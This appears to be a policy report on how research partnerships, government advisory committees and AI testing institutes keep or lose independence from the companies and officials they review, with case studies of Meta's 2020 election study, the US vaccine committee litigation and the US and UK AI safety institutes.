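In 2020 King and Persily also recommended two political communication scholars, Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University, to lead a study of how Facebook and Instagram affected that year's US presidential election. Stroud and Tucker assembled a team of 17 academics to work with Facebook's researchers. The Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram* described the academics' access as "no-strings-attached" and said they could publish whatever they found without interference.

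The project also had an outside observer, or rapporteur, whose job was to judge whether Meta had captured the academics. Michael Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, attended about 350 online meetings and read emails, drafts, governing documents and journal reviews. He held 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and members of the academic team, and also interviewed other Meta employees, research funders and academic experts. Wagner was well placed to judge the project because he had no paper of his own to finish and so did not need Meta's goodwill.

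He published his conclusions in *Science* in July 2023, alongside the project's first papers. He wrote that the research was rigorous and trustworthy, but that the project should not be a model for others because it had "independence by permission" from Meta, Facebook's parent company. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) reported that others involved in the project shared this reservation.

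In *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* (Hendrix, 2023), Wagner explained that the academics controlled the design of the studies and the interpretation of the results. An academic was always the lead author, and Meta's executives were not supposed to see the findings until a few weeks before publication. Meta paid for the research, but the academics took no money from it. To keep that independence, they gave up access to raw data about individual users, which scholars often get by becoming temporary employees. Meta's researchers ran the analyses, and the academics checked the code or watched the work over a shared screen.

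Meta could also refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds, and it would not let the academics invent new features to test. They could study what happened when someone left Facebook for a while or saw posts in date order, but not whether a feed designed to reduce polarisation would do so. Even if the available changes made little difference, a better one might still exist.

A team of academics wanted data on who followed whom, but Meta refused to give them individual records. After *Science* had accepted their paper, one of them expressed regret about the missing data, and a Meta researcher replied that they could have used network data after all. Another team on the same project was already working with a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions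 truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. Models of company boards suggest that a duty to answer questions helps only people who know what to ask.

The order of publication raised a similar doubt. The project planned 17 papers, and Meta's researchers recommended finishing the experiments first. They had also told Wagner that the experiments were the papers least likely to find large effects. The academics agreed to the order, and it had an innocent reason, since experiments are quicker to analyse and top journals like them. The project could instead have started with a broad account of how information moves through Facebook. That paper was slower work, but its lead author, an assistant professor, needed it for a tenure case.

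The first four papers found that algorithms strongly shape what people see and that liberals and conservatives see very different political news. *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023) reports that changing the feed for a few months did not measurably change participants' political attitudes. Removing reshared posts left people knowing less about politics.

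Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the experiments added to evidence that its platforms' key features do not "alone" cause harmful polarisation. Meta had wanted to release his statement before the papers, but held it back after Stroud and Tucker objected. Wagner thought the statement went beyond the evidence, and that few serious people had ever blamed social media alone. According to Columbia Journalism Review, some of the academics and officials at *Science* also objected. Meta asked the journal to add a question mark to its headline, "Wired to Split", and the journal replied that it considered its presentation fair. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) quoted Wagner on the results and claimed "full operational and intellectual independence" for the academics, a stronger description than Wagner's own.

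*Science* published the finding that Facebook's algorithms were not major drivers of misinformation during the election, which NYU described as "something of a surprise" after almost a decade of evidence to the contrary. In 2024, other researchers objected in the same journal that Meta had been running emergency measures against misinformation during the experiment. The comparison group, which kept the standard feed, had therefore not seen the feed that Facebook normally provides.

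Suppose, for illustration, that 8 in every 100 posts are unreliable under the normal algorithm, 5 under the emergency settings, and 6 in a feed in date order. Researchers who ran an experiment during the emergency would measure everything correctly and find that the algorithm reduces misinformation, although in an ordinary month it increases it.

The academics had a fair defence, because they were studying the election and had measured the feed as it was at the time. Meta had also said publicly before the vote that it had emergency measures ready. But the academics could not tell from this which measures were active, for which users and on which days. A dated log of changes to the feed would have let them test how much the measures mattered. Anyone who evaluates an AI model through its developer's servers needs the same kind of log, because the developer can change a safety filter or replace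 the model during the tests.

Some critics think better agreements are not enough. Giglietto reports in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?* that Kevin Munger, a political scientist, argues that the law should compel platforms to measure and disclose their own effects. Such a law would remove the need for permission, but somebody would still have to check the disclosures. Wagner acknowledges that in 2020 the realistic alternative to a study on Meta's terms was no study on this scale.

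### Access terms worth writing down

An advisory board cannot change the law, but it can negotiate its own terms before its members let a project use their names, which is when the company most wants their agreement.

Reviewers with a right to demand documents should first have a right to a catalogue of what exists. The team that wanted network data would have asked a better question with a list of every dataset available to the project. For an AI developer, the catalogue would cover evaluations, including abandoned ones, as well as incident reports, model versions and changes to settings. The right should extend to the parent company and to any business that later takes over the work, but DeepMind's panel had no such right over either.

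Reviewers need direct contact with staff, and staff who volunteer information need protection. When DeepMind Health described how employees could raise concerns, it listed managers, a clinical safety officer, a weekly risk meeting and an information governance manager, but not its own Independent Reviewers, who were free to receive such concerns and publish them. Wagner wants legal protection for platform researchers who share more than their employers would like. A board's contract cannot provide legal protection, but it can forbid the company to punish anyone for talking to a board member.

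Anyone who gives a board technical help should report to the board. First Base had access to DeepMind's systems and reported to the panel, whereas the election academics relied on Meta's employees to run their analyses. The panel spent £59,315 in its first year on a secretariat, a two-week security review and some expert opinions. That sum would pay for little of the testing a large AI model needs, so the company should agree to pay for any reasonable test the board orders, and an outside arbitrator should decide what is reasonable.

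Confidentiality is the hardest term to get right. Members hear less if they accept no secrecy, as Huppert found, but under complete secrecy they learn things they can't act on. King and Persily proposed giving one group full access without publication, but a commission that can neither publish nor compel the release of data can only persuade. A better compromise might let members accept secrecy on listed subjects, such as patient records, unrepaired security faults and pending deals, for a fixed number of months. The board, not the company, should decide whether an item belongs on the list. The agreement should also state that secrecy never covers a finding that people are in danger.

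Finally, members need an explicit right to say that the company refused them something. Outsiders know about the missing data largely because Social Science One's European advisers and Wagner both used this freedom. It works best as a routine, so the board could publish a quarterly table of what it requested, when, and what arrived, with any request unanswered after 30 days counted as refused. Delay would then count against the company, much as BP's contract treated BP's silence about a draft as consent. Cautious members would also find a routine table easier to sign than a public protest, and the company could give its reasons for any refusal in the next column.

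## Government advisory committees: appointment, dismissal and the courts

Committees that advise the US government have rights under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, whereas an outside board at a technology company has only the rights it negotiates. Outsiders can sue when an official breaks the Act, and their cases show which protections judges will enforce. So far, some judges have been willing to examine how officials choose a committee's members, but they have done little to stop dismissals.

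### What the 1972 Act requires

An agency must file a charter before a committee meets, stating the committee's purpose, whom it advises and how long it should last. Most charters lapse after two years unless the agency renews them. The agency must announce meetings in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, open them to the public with limited exceptions, and make the papers available. The Act also guards against inappropriate influence by the appointing authority and requires the membership to be "fairly balanced" in the points of view represented and the functions the committee performs.

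The Supreme Court has described the Act's main purposes as making committees more accountable to the public and reducing wasteful spending on them. Congress worried more about committees that met in private and multiplied unnoticed than about officials who bully their advisers, and it left those officials a great deal of power.

The official who sets up a committee usually decides its size, its members and how long they serve. The Act lists no grounds for dismissal, and under US law the power to appoint someone generally includes the power to remove them unless a statute provides otherwise. A federal officer must call or approve every meeting, so an agency can stop a committee from giving advice by never convening it.

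Courts disagree about whether they can enforce even the balance rule. In 2008 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held in a case about trade committees that the rule's wording gave judges no usable standard. The First Circuit, which covers most of New England, took the opposite view in 2020 in a case about the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

### The environmental agency's panels

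The two EPA panels that matter most here are the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, which reviews the science behind national limits on air pollution, and the larger Science Advisory Board, which covers the rest of the agency's research. In October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, barred anyone with an EPA research grant from serving on the agency's advisory committees, except people from state, tribal and local governments.

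Pruitt's reasoning had some merit. A scientist whose laboratory depends on EPA grants has a reason not to displease the EPA, and people have the same worry about a university centre funded by an AI developer. But the ban on grant holders applied mostly to academics and left scientists employed by regulated companies free to serve. It also excluded many of the people who knew the subject best, a difficulty that the FDA acknowledged with a strict rule for drug trial committees. Ethics rules already kept grant holders out of decisions that affected their own grants.

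Three courts ruled against the EPA in early 2020. In February a federal judge in New York found that the agency had not adequately explained the bar. In March the First Circuit revived a lawsuit that a lower court had dismissed, holding that judges could decide whether a committee was fairly balanced. In April the appeals court in Washington, DC, found that the agency had ignored its own earlier view that grant holders could serve. The EPA dropped the policy that summer.

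None of these rulings prevents an agency from excluding grant holders if it properly explains its decision, and none protected any particular scientist's seat. The US Department of Justice's *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* (2026) stresses that the remedy in the First Circuit case was directed at a written directive, not at anyone's appointment. The same preference would have been harder to challenge if the official who held it had never written it down.

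In 2019, the Government Accountability Office reported gaps in the EPA's records of how it picked its advisers. For appointments to two committees in the 2018 fiscal year, the files lacked the staff's reasons for proposing particular candidates, although the agency's own procedure called for them. Ethics officials had also failed to sign 17 of the 74 financial disclosure forms that the auditors examined, or 23%. Unless staff record whom they would choose and why, outsiders cannot see when a political appointee has overruled them.

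In March 2021 Michael Regan, who ran the EPA under President Biden, dismissed every member of both panels. He called publicly for nominations, allowed the dismissed members to reapply, and named new panels that June and August. In early 2025 the second Trump administration dismissed the members it had inherited and began again. According to Malone and Malone's *ACIP Goes Back to Court*, advisers removed in 2021 sued, arguing that the new panels were not fairly balanced, but a federal district court rejected their claims. Robert Malone has a personal stake in the precedent, because a judge later suspended his appointment to a different committee.

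Each side could say it was undoing the other's damage. But after two rounds, a scientist who joins either panel can expect to leave when the administration changes. Readers will reasonably wonder whether a panel's advice on soot reflects the evidence or the administration that picked its members, even if every member is honest.

### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices has advised the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, since 1964. Its members vote in public on how doctors should use vaccines, and the CDC's director can adopt, change or reject their recommendations. Once the director adopts a recommendation, most private insurers must cover the vaccine at no charge, and Medicaid, which insures people on low incomes, must cover it too. The committee's advice therefore has large financial effects on patients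 and manufacturers.

On 9 June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, dismissed all 17 members. He cited their financial ties to drug companies, according to tdefender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*. Two days later, less than four months after taking office, he announced the first of their successors. Choosing a member had historically taken about two years, with a wide call for candidates, letters of recommendation and a review by a steering committee.

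The new committee voted in June 2025 against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a preservative. In September it stopped recommending routine COVID vaccination, and in December it voted 8–3 to leave the decision on hepatitis B vaccination to parents when a newborn's mother had tested negative for the virus. In January 2026 the CDC's acting director cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from 17 to 11 without consulting the committee.

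The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had already sued. On 16 March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal district judge in Massachusetts, suspended several of the government's actions until he could decide the whole case. His order, which the US Department of Justice attached to its motion, treats them quite differently.

| Government's action | Murphy's order of March 2026 | Part of the appeal? |
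|---|---|---|
| Dismissing the 17 members | No ruling against it, and no reinstatement | No |
| Appointing 13 successors | Suspended, as a likely breach of the balance rule | Yes |
| Appointing two more in February 2026 | Left alone, because the plaintiffs had not challenged them | No |
| The new committee's votes | Suspended | No |
| Cutting routine vaccinations without the committee | Suspended | No |
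| Kennedy's May 2025 order on COVID vaccines | No relief | No |

(The American College of Physicians' *Federal Judge Blocks Immunization Schedule Changes, Stays ACIP Member Appointments* (2026) told readers that the ruling had overturned the May order too, which it had not.)

Murphy first judged the appointments against the committee's purpose. He found that at most six of the 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines, including the two newest, whom he assumed to be qualified. Six others appeared to have none, among them a psychiatrist and a transplant surgeon whose competence in their own fields he did not doubt. He considered the experience of the remaining three too limited or too old. One of them was Malone, whose work on mRNA technology dated from the 1980s and 1990s. Murphy reasoned that a committee of people without the relevant expertise could not represent a balance of views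 among those who had it.

Retsef Levi, a management professor whom Murphy placed in the same group, told The Defender that he did not see how a judge was qualified to assess this. The objection is fair, but Murphy answered that he had not invented the standard. The committee's charter, which Kennedy had signed, requires knowledge of immunisation or expertise in vaccines, and a separate "membership balance plan" describes how the agency should find such people. The government had defended its choices with little more than the short biographies on the committee's website.

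A standard that an agency writes for itself lasts only as long as the agency wants to keep it. Federal regulations required committees to have a balance plan until the government dropped the requirement in December 2025. The vaccine committee still had its plan, so Murphy could use it. A future secretary could rewrite the plan and charter, give a reason, and then appoint the same people. A judge would have much less to compare the appointments with.

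The Act's clause on inappropriate influence by the appointing authority addresses the subject of this report most directly, and it might have been a firmer basis. The plaintiffs relied on it in the most important case on that subject, but Murphy had already found a likely breach of the balance rule and did not rule on the clause.

Murphy criticised both the dismissals and the hasty appointments, but his legal finding concerned the new committee's membership and how Kennedy had chosen it. The 17 dismissed members were not reinstated, so an official who wanted them removed would still have achieved that. The suspension of 13 of their successors left the committee with two members, too few to hold a vote.

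Kennedy did not get the new vaccine schedule, however. Several statutes name the committee and tie insurance and public benefits to its recommendations, a protection that most advisory bodies lack. Murphy concluded that the CDC must at least consider the committee's advice before changing the schedule, so the January cuts were probably unlawful regardless of who sat on the committee. The government had argued that no court could review the decision. In response to a question from Murphy, its lawyer said this would be true even if the CDC began promoting measles infection.

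### The appeal

The government appealed only against the suspension of the 13 appointments, in case No. 26-1503 at the First Circuit. It argued that courts can review an agency's final actions, but that appointing an adviser is not one because it changes nobody's rights. A bad recommendation could harm doctors or patients only after the CDC's director adopted it, the government said, and they could challenge that decision instead. It said Murphy had made himself responsible for checking the credentials of advisers across the whole government.

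The plaintiffs had made this argument easier. When Murphy asked earlier whether the 1972 Act covered the vaccine committee at all, they replied that it did, because the committee's recommendations have no effect until the director adopts them. The less power a committee has, the more clearly the Act applies to it, but the harder it is for anyone trying to enforce the balance rule to show that an unbalanced membership has injured anybody.

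In the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Brief of Plaintiffs-Appellees*, the medical groups answer that they have a direct interest in the committee's work and that its lack of balance harms them now. They add that the government's brief never claims the new committee was fairly balanced. They also deny that Murphy shut the committee down, saying Kennedy remained free to appoint a balanced one. The government's lawyer, Matthew Zorn, told the appeals court that any new committee would be "right back in court".

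The remedy looked like the weakest part of the order when three judges heard the appeal on 6 October 2026. Murphy had found fault with the qualifications of nine members but suspended 13 because he considered the whole appointment process tainted. He thought that choosing which of them to keep would amount to picking the committee himself. Chief Judge David Barron said that the order did not explain why the law allowed Murphy to block the appointees, according to the Cyprus Mail's *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments* (2026). Law360's *1st Circ. Sees Gaps In Order Halting RFK's Vaccine Advisers* also reported that a judge had difficulty identifying the authority for the order. If the First Circuit reverses Murphy on that point alone, it will not have to decide whether the committee was balanced.

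The appeal was still pending in mid-November, eight months after the order. *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, a newsletter by Jaxen that is hostile to the ruling, reports that by then the committee had cancelled three meetings and scheduled the next for 24–26 February 2027. On 30 October the CDC published a call for nominations, roughly the step the plaintiffs had said it could take all along.

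Meanwhile, the empty committee had begun to affect patients. Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen* describes an mRNA flu vaccine that the FDA approved in August 2026 for people aged 50 and over. Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older Americans, covers it because Congress wrote coverage of flu vaccines into law. Private insurers do not have to cover it, because the committee has made no recommendation, and some people between 50 and 64 have paid for it themselves. Giving a committee a required role in decisions protects it from being ignored, but also allows a long fight over its membership to delay decisions nobody objects to.

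### Trump v. Slaughter and the power to dismiss

Congress could try to fill the gap in the 1972 Act by allowing officials to dismiss advisers only for cause. It has long protected the heads of some powerful agencies this way. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court removed that protection from the commissioners of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in a decision that threatens the same protection at dozens of other agencies.

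President Trump removed Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC, which enforces competition and consumer protection law, because her service did not fit his administration's priorities. The statute allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court had upheld that restriction in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), reasoning that the FTC's work was more like that of a legislature or a court than of the executive. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains how six of the nine justices reached the opposite conclusion and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

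They argued that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, the President. Whoever exercises part of that power must therefore answer to him, and officials answer to him only if he can remove them at will. In their view, the FTC exercises executive power when it issues binding rules, decides cases and sues companies. The three dissenters replied that the Constitution does not mention removal, that the founders disagreed about it, and that Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887.

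The majority declined to define the limits of executive power or to decide what happens to specialist courts, such as the Tax Court, and to "inferior officers", who have limited authority and work under a more senior official. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 the same day, the Federal Reserve, which sets interest rates, kept its protection because of the country's long history of central banks that presidents did not control.

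The Court was not ruling on purely advisory committees, but its reasoning gives Congress a decent argument for protecting them, because a group whose advice an official can reject does not enforce anything. The argument is weaker than it was before June, though. The Court used to recognise an exception, derived from *Humphrey's Executor*, for expert bodies without substantial executive power. A government lawyer could now say that the exception fell with that case, and that advisers who hold federal posts are part of an executive branch that the President must be able to direct. Most committees are unaffected, since no statute protects their members from dismissal.

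The law is clearer when a committee's advice is binding. The Preventive Services Task Force is a panel of outside experts, and insurers must cover the medical services to which it gives its top ratings. Congress wanted its members to be independent and, as far as practicable, free of political pressure. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), the Supreme Court held that their power over coverage made them officers of the United States and that the health secretary could remove them at will.

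In the US government, a safety review body that gains the power to make decisions may lose its protection from dismissal. Congress could let the government's AI testing centre block the release of a model, for example, but it probably could not protect whoever made that decision from dismissal by the President. An advisory body might keep its members longer but have less effect.

Congress can also require Senate approval of appointments, a minimum number of members for a valid decision, or a vote of more than a simple majority. The Congressional Research Service notes that such procedures can stop one party from controlling a commission outright but may also leave it unable to act quickly, or at all. The vaccine committee is an example of how this can happen.

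*Slaughter* concerns the President's power over the federal government. It does not prevent a university or a private AI developer from promising to remove its board members only for cause, and *Cook* offers a useful model for the wording. According to Paul Weiss, a law firm, the Court held that cause must imply unfitness for the post, not merely a wish for a more congenial replacement. It also held that Lisa Cook, the governor Trump had tried to remove, was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a chance to respond and a deadline for doing so. A funder that had to follow those steps could still remove a member for misconduct, but would struggle to remove one over an unwelcome paper.

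### David Nutt and the British rules

British ministers have had at least as much freedom to dismiss advisers. The best-known dismissal was over public comments by David Nutt, a psychiatrist and pharmacologist who chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs. Ministers must consult the council before they change a drug's legal classification, but they can reject its advice. They had recently done so twice, moving cannabis to a stricter class and refusing to move ecstasy to a milder one.

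In October 2009 a research centre at King's College London published a lecture in which Nutt criticised the cannabis decision and argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than several illegal drugs. Alan Johnson, the home secretary, dismissed him within days. Johnson, who did not dispute Nutt's competence, objected that a government adviser could not also campaign against government policy, because the public would no longer know which message was official.

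Two members of the council resigned almost at once, and three more followed after a meeting with Johnson in November. Resignation had more force here than usual because the law required the council to include people from particular professions, such as veterinary medicine. When its veterinary member, Polly Taylor, resigned in March 2010, just as ministers wanted advice on banning the drug mephedrone, critics asked whether the council could still lawfully give any. The ban went ahead. In 2011 Parliament removed the requirement, which made seats easier to fill but reduced the members' bargaining power.

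The dismissal did little to suppress Nutt's views. A university paid his salary, not the Home Office, so he was able to set up an independent committee on drugs and keep publishing. An adviser whose research depended on Home Office data or grants would have been in a weaker position, like the academics who needed Facebook's records.

Scientists used the outcry to press for written rules, and the government issued its *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government* in March 2010. The principles allow advisers to publish their research, speak to the press, and make their advice public even when it conflicts with policy. Ministers who reject advice should explain why, and on important matters they should normally meet the committee's chair before rejecting it. Advisers should respect the government's right to consider factors other than science, and make clear in what capacity they are speaking.

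An earlier draft called for ministers and advisers to work towards a shared position. The government removed this after researchers objected that it would pressure advisers to agree. The final text says instead that neither side should act to undermine mutual trust. Taylor and others also disliked this wording, with some reason, since a minister in Johnson's position could say he had lost trust in the adviser. The principles do not list grounds for dismissal or create a body to which a dismissed adviser can appeal.

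A separate code of practice for scientific advisory committees, first issued in 2001 and revised several times since, covers everyday business. Under the code, which is guidance rather than law, committees should publish their advice and minutes, declare members' interests, and state how uncertain they are and where they disagree. A British committee that followed both documents would have a better right to publish than most American ones, whose statute opens their meetings but does not cover what members may tell journalists afterwards. But the British committee could not rely on anything like the balance rule in court.

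Ministers also kept control over appointments. In 2019 the Home Office rejected a candidate for the drugs council, Niamh Eastwood, after checking her social media posts for criticism of government policy. Alex Stevens, a criminologist on the council, resigned over what he called political vetting. Eastwood was vetted before she had a seat, so the rules on how to treat advisers did not protect her.

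### Whether governments should choose their own advisers

Elected governments have a serious argument for choosing and dismissing their advisers. When Kennedy dismissed the vaccine committee, he wrote that the previous administration had appointed all 17 members, 13 of them in 2024, and that without dismissals the new administration could not have appointed a majority until 2028. Voters had chosen a president who promised to change health policy, and for most of his term the official advice would have come from his opponents' appointees. Malone News' *The Administrative State vs. The People's Mandate* makes the argument more angrily, describing a bureaucratic fortress that procedural technicalities and sympathetic judges protect from the electorate.

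Previously, the vaccine committee looked for candidates partly by writing to its past and present members and to 30 outside organisations, including medical societies whose members give vaccines for a living. Such people know who is good, but they are also likely to recommend people who think as they do, and voters cannot remove them. Expert advice also involves value judgements, such as how much a rare injury should count against a common benefit, and a doctorate gives nobody special authority to make those judgements.

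Ministers make the final decision whoever advises them. Johnson could reject Nutt's advice on cannabis, and his government did. The CDC's director could have rejected the old committee's recommendations, provided he asked for them and gave his reasons. Neither government needed new advisers to carry out its policy. A new panel adds expert approval for a decision the government has already made. The American Academy of Pediatrics warns in its brief that a restored committee would lend a "patina of regularity" to changes Kennedy wanted anyway. That makes it harder for voters to judge his policy, because they can no longer see where he and the specialists disagree.

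Congress is elected too, and it passed the balance rule and wrote the vaccine committee into the insurance laws. A secretary who objects to these provisions can ask Congress to change them. The principle behind *Slaughter*, that people who use the government's power must answer to an elected president, also has less force for advisers, because they cannot fine a company or withdraw a vaccine.

The reply is stronger against mass dismissal than against political appointment. An elected government should be able to appoint people with different views, as long as they know the subject, and a panel that never changed would deserve some of Kennedy's suspicion. Where a particular member did have a conflict of interest, that was a reason for the member to be recused or removed, but it did not justify dismissing all 17 together.

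Staggering appointments would address his complaint about timing better than dismissing members. A new administration faced a long wait largely because its predecessor had filled 13 of the 17 seats in one year. If four or five seats fell vacant every year, any government could appoint a majority in two or three rounds. The rule would have to bind both incoming and outgoing governments, and prevent the outgoing one from leaving seats empty and then filling them all before an election.

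## AI institutes and safety bodies funded by governments

Several statutes name the US vaccine committee, which is why a judge could object when officials bypassed it. The American and British offices that test AI models for dangerous abilities have no statute of their own. Their staff are public employees, politicians choose the offices' leaders, and neither office can order a developer to do anything. If a government dislikes its office's findings, a board of outsiders would be one of the few checks on that government.

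### The US centre

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and technical standards. AI developers voluntarily gave it access to their models. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). By October 2026 its name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI.

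Lutnick also gave the centre new tasks. According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand*, it would evaluate models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. These tasks conflict, because if the centre reported that an American model could help someone build a weapon, a foreign regulator could cite the report to justify regulating the model.

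In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI developer Anthropic, became the centre's director. The White House removed him four days later, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House removed him after realising where he had worked. Some officials thought the removal stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article based largely on unnamed sources.

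Burns's past employment was a conflict of interest, since he would have overseen tests of his former employer's models. The usual remedies are selling shares and recusal, and the UK used both for the chair of its institute. But a quarrel between the White House and Anthropic is no reason to doubt his judgement. Because the White House could remove him at will, it never had to establish whether the reason was the conflict of interest or the quarrel.

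Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, took over that month and resigned in July. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed his departure. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head and still held both jobs in November.

Meanwhile the centre had stopped publishing its assessments of AI models. There is little doubt about this, since members of Congress were asking about the halt by August, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, described it as continuing in November. The Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources said that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had ordered the halt in June while the government carried out a new executive order on AI. They also said that White House officials had made the centre take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

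The government may have had a good reason for the pause. A report on how well a model breaks into computers could help people who want to use it that way, and officials setting up a new testing process might reasonably want to settle first what is safe to publish. But the pause has lasted five months. A rule that any such pause expires after 60 days, unless an official renews it in writing with reasons, would have allowed for the security concern without letting the pause continue by default.

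### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October CNA carried a report from the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office. The Information cited an unnamed White House official. It also quoted an unnamed Commerce official as saying that six months earlier Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to co-manage the centre.

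The Associated Press followed on 8 November with a slightly different account. Two former officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, said the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two stories may describe the same arrangement. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions, so neither story has official confirmation.

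Critics worry that the White House could soften or bury findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others argue that being closer to the president would bring the centre prominence and perhaps money, both of which it needs. Its budget is about $10 million a year, which the Associated Press puts at an eighth of its British counterpart's.

Events of the past year give some support to the second view. In 2026 the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6. According to Transformer, the centre had only a minor role in these decisions, although it seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline. Presidential aides, cabinet members and business leaders had more influence. Being in a separate department had not given the centre's technical judgement much influence.

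Closeness to the president would help if the centre's main job were to advise him, since people who share his aims can tell him more. It helps the public less, because the public needs to know about test results the president would prefer to keep quiet. If the anonymous accounts are right, one of the two officials who would supervise the centre's staff told them to stop publishing.

Industry support does not show that the centre is independent. OpenAI called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities, and talked with the administration about preserving the centre's power. The company may sincerely want good tests. But the executive order could give security officials more say over new models, and a developer might well prefer a civilian tester that cannot delay a launch.

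These accounts mention government officials, companies that lobbied and members of Congress who asked questions, but no outside board. NIST does have a board of outsiders, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, which federal law created to review the agency's policy, budget and programmes. The same law lets NIST's director appoint the members, and since July that director has also run the centre. Trump has asked his Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risks, but the council advises him and does not supervise the centre.

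Even a board whose members lacked the security clearance to read the assessments could have published a list of the tests the centre had finished, with dates. Congress would then have known in June how much was going unpublished.

### The UK AI Security Institute

The UK's institute began in June 2023 as a government taskforce on AI. It has been better funded and more stable than the American centre, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to the AI Security Institute. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, has chaired it since the start. *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (UK government, 2024) describes him as a "ministerial direct appointee", so the science secretary chose him.

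More is public about Hogarth's terms than about those of anyone else on the institute's boards. He agreed to give up investments that conflicted with the institute's work, and sold his shares in three AI companies within its scope, including Anthropic, and in one outside it. The government fixed the sale price at the shares' value in June 2023 so that he would not profit from anything that happened after his appointment. He kept a holding in a fourth company in scope, Stability AI, but arranged to receive no personal gain from it. He may remain a partner at the investment firm Plural, but he takes no part in its decisions about companies the institute might test, or in the institute's purchases from companies in which he has a stake.

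These sensible rules show that a government can appoint someone who knows the industry without ignoring his investments. Hogarth's tenure is less secure. His first term lasted 18 months and his second about a year, to 9 December 2025, according to the register that the UK government last updated in February 2025. He evidently stayed on, because Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* described him as chair in July 2026, but the register lists no later term. A chair who serves short terms and depends on a minister to renew them has the same reason to be cautious as a board member who wants a second term.

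The institute also has an advisory board, which the Frontier AI Taskforce announced in September 2023 that it had set up itself. techUK's *Frontier AI Taskforce* names seven members. Four of them worked for the government in some capacity: the director of GCHQ (the UK's signals intelligence agency), the deputy national security adviser, the chief scientific adviser for national security, and the prime minister's representative for that year's AI summit. The others included two prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano. Christiano later took a post at the US centre.

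A year later the institute was calling this group its External Advisory Board. Although its members came from outside the institute, most were part of the government that funds it. The head of GCHQ can give the institute information about hostile states that academics don't have, and can take its warnings to ministers. But she is badly placed to object if a minister suppresses a finding, because she serves the same government.

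As of June 2026, the institute's description of itself included only one sentence about the board, which named only Bengio. It did not cover who appoints members, how long they serve or who can remove them, and it mentioned no minutes or right to publish. The board may have good rules on all of this, but the description gives an outsider little basis for judging whether it could resist a minister. The British government's rules for its drugs advisers are more informative on this question, and they are published.

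### A new name and a new department

Peter Kyle, then science secretary, announced in February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and that he had "instructed" it to take a leading role in testing models from any country. He also set up a team on criminal misuse to work with the Home Office.

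How much this changed is debatable. Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the new name reflected what the team's priorities had always been, and both documents kept possible danger from AI models themselves on the agenda. Other parts of his department were already working on bias. An elected minister is entitled to decide which risks a public laboratory studies. But neither document mentions the advisory board, and a change of remit is one of the easiest occasions for such a board to publish an opinion.

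The institute moved in July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the science department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* put AI strategy, the use of AI across the public sector and the AI Security Institute in the Cabinet Office. Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise at random, but as chair he could not prevent the move.

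The institute is now close to the prime minister, much as supporters of the American plan want the US centre to be close to the president. It was already well connected before the move, as Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. Transformer credits the institute with more influence across government than the US centre has. It also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic list several weaknesses the institute found in their recent models, but none found by the US centre. The institute's larger budget could explain much of that difference.

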